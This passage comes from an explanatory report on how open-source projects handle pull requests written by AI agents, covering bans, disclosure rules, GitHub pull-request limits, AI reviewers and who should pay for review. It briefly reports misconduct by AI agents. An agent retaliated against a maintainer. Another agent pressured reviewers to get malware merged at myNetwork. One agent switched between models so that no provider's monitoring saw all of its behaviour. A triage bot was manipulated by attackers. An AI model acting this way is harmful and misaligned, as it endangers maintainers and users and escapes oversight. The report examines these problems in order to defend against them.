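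Nobody can check most of this account, and one incident doesn't show how often agents retaliate. But a maintainer who expects a public argument may be tempted to merge a doubtful change to avoid it. At myNetwork, an agent also pressured people who questioned its code, in that case to get malware accepted. Signed commits would not have protected Shambaugh, because they would have identified the agent's account and not the person behind it. Monitoring by AI companies would also have been limited, because the agent switched between models and each company would have seen only part of its behaviour.

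### Bans and required disclosure

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and communities. They classed 14 as mainly prohibiting AI contributions, 40 as allowing them on certain conditions, and 13 as applying the same standards whatever tools people use. They deliberately chose projects with AI rules, so these numbers don't show how common bans are.

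Some projects ban AI-generated code for legal reasons. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, rejects it because the copyright status of a model's output is unsettled. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that such code is tainted and requires written approval before anyone commits it. A ban also lets maintainers close a pull request without debating its merits. However, it turns away good work from honest contributors and can be evaded by anyone who hides their use of AI.

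Bans don't stop agents from submitting code. Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, bans all generative AI, yet its maintainers flagged 291 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data. There might have been more without the ban, and it may have made the flagged ones quicker to close.

Projects usually require disclosure so that maintainers know how closely to review a change, but contributors often don't comply. They disclosed the use of AI at the start in only 14% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The sample leaves out people who disclosed their use and sent something good, so these figures don't show that most AI users hide it. Like the Linux kernel's label, disclosure mainly helps with contributors who are careless but honest.

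Many projects also require a person to take responsibility. CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, holds the human contributor solely responsible and doesn't accept "The AI generated it" as an excuse. Such a rule saves review time if the contributor can explain the change and correct its mistakes. But if an agent also writes the explanations, as Lamb suspects happens in many replies to his reviews, the maintainer is still supervising somebody else's agent without pay.

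### Limits on outsiders

A few projects have closed to outside pull requests. tldraw called its closure a temporary measure until GitHub offered better tools for managing contributions. Closing cuts the number of pull requests to review, and projects with capable agents of their own may lose little code. But they may lose future maintainers, since people have traditionally joined projects by first sending small fixes. Afroz and colleagues worry that projects will survive the volume of pull requests this way but slowly run out of maintainers.

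In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he will give priority to people who use the software. He used to put newcomers first because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. He now thinks people can learn more quickly from AI tools than from overworked maintainers.

In June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests each person without write access may have open at once, which restricts outside contributions without blocking them entirely. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards the limit, but drafts do not, and that maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, they can also set one limit for all of an organisation's projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). curl recently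 lowered its limit to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI.

In GitHub's article, maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew praise the limits, but GitHub chose the quotations and gives no figures on how the limits changed review time or quality. The limits should work well against one enthusiastic person with an agent, but they work less well against someone with 50 accounts, who could still have 100 pull requests open at curl, or someone who sends one pull request to each of 500 projects. GitHub is exploring ways to limit activity across projects. Vouching lists and limits on new accounts do more to stop attackers, but they also shut out more honest newcomers.

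### Automated checks and what maintainers prefer

Other projects accept AI-written code if it passes their automated checks. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible responses, then asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Response | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and security checks | 73% |
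| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs without a review | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand their change | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Flagging risky submissions by signs such as account age or size | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Verifying contributors' identity or requiring an endorsement | 39% |

The survey measured what people were willing to do, and there is no comparable measurement of how much time each response saves. The two most popular responses take relatively little effort to set up. Verified identity and endorsements ranked second to last of the 11 responses, although they would probably have done more than the others to keep the agent out of myNetwork. People who want less work may therefore choose different responses from people who want protection from attackers.

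Stricter tests have the fewest side effects because they apply equally to everyone and don't require a maintainer to guess who used AI. However, they don't show whether the project needs the change. Lamb still sees plenty of AI-written code that is correct but solves a problem nobody has.

### Whether AI reviewers save time

curl uses AI tools to review pull requests in addition to its human reviewers. Stenberg's post *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) describes them as regularly catching problems that people then fix. That is good evidence that they improve the code, but it doesn't show that they save time, since curl's maintainers still do their own reviews. At the company that doubled its output, AI reviewers covered most changes by the end, while the share that any person reviewed fell. The company may have saved time mainly by having people check less.

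An AI reviewer might not save a small project any time. Suppose it cuts the maintainer's time on each pull request from 20 minutes to 12, but the maintainer spends 30 minutes a week updating its instructions and dismissing false alarms. The maintainer would save 50 minutes in a week with ten pull requests but lose six minutes in a week with three.

Checking AI findings can also cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting through them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells competing tools, and the calculation assumes that a person reads every finding. Removing duplicates automatically would reduce the labour cost, and Aniszczyk and colleagues consider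 this one of the most promising uses of AI for maintainers.

An AI reviewer can also give attackers a new way in, as Cline's manipulated triage bot did. Volunteers who install one should check its permissions first, which adds a short task to their work.

### Who should pay

GitHub and the package registries can reduce the work that the controls create for everyone. A safer default built by a single team could save 100,000 projects an hour each. npm did something like this when it made provenance automatic with trusted publishing. Defaults can also break pipelines that volunteers then have to repair, so a platform should test them on real projects first. Attacks create work for registries too, as the clean-up at RubyGems showed, and a registry run by a non-profit organisation can't easily absorb many of them.

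Platforms can do less about review, because somebody who knows the project has to decide whether it needs a change. This takes paid time, and the companies that use the software are the obvious ones to pay for it. Stenberg asks them to buy support contracts so that curl can pay more developers. But a company benefits from a safer curl whether or not it pays, so many contribute nothing. The Cyber Resilience Act may change this a little by making manufacturers responsible for the components they use. Aniszczyk and colleagues fear that some manufacturers will instead fix their own copies of a project, leaving the original maintainers with no more help than before.

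Public funding avoids the problem of companies waiting for each other to pay. GitHub is campaigning for a European Sovereign Tech Fund to support open-source maintenance. The argument is the same as for roads, which everyone uses and few would pay for voluntarily. A fund would still have to choose among thousands of projects, and taxpayers would cover costs for some very profitable companies.

AI developers have a more direct responsibility, since their products generate much of the extra work. Some already help. Anthropic, for example, scans projects for free and gives some maintainers access to advanced models through Project Glasswing. This helps with finding bugs, but curl is short of people to assess and fix them. AI companies could do more good by paying for that work or, like Aisle, having their own staff help with it. Charging a company for each bad pull request would be harder, because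 maintainers often can't tell which model wrote it, and an agent like the one at matplotlib may use several.

In March 2026, a coalition of technology companies committed $12.5 million to open-source security through OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a related funding project. If each person costs $150,000 a year, that would pay about 83 people for one year, shared among all the projects that need help. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, launched in 2024, offered $10,000 and security training to each project it selected. Reviewing ten agent pull requests a week at 20 minutes each takes about 173 hours a year, so $10,000 would cover that work for a year at roughly $58 an hour.

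Grants of that size are better suited to one-off work than to review, which continues after the money runs out. One-off work includes setting up trusted publishing or repairing an unsafe workflow. New reviewers also need time to learn a project and earn its trust. Stenberg wrote that it was already a little late for short-term help, because the people who would have to train newcomers were busy with the reports.
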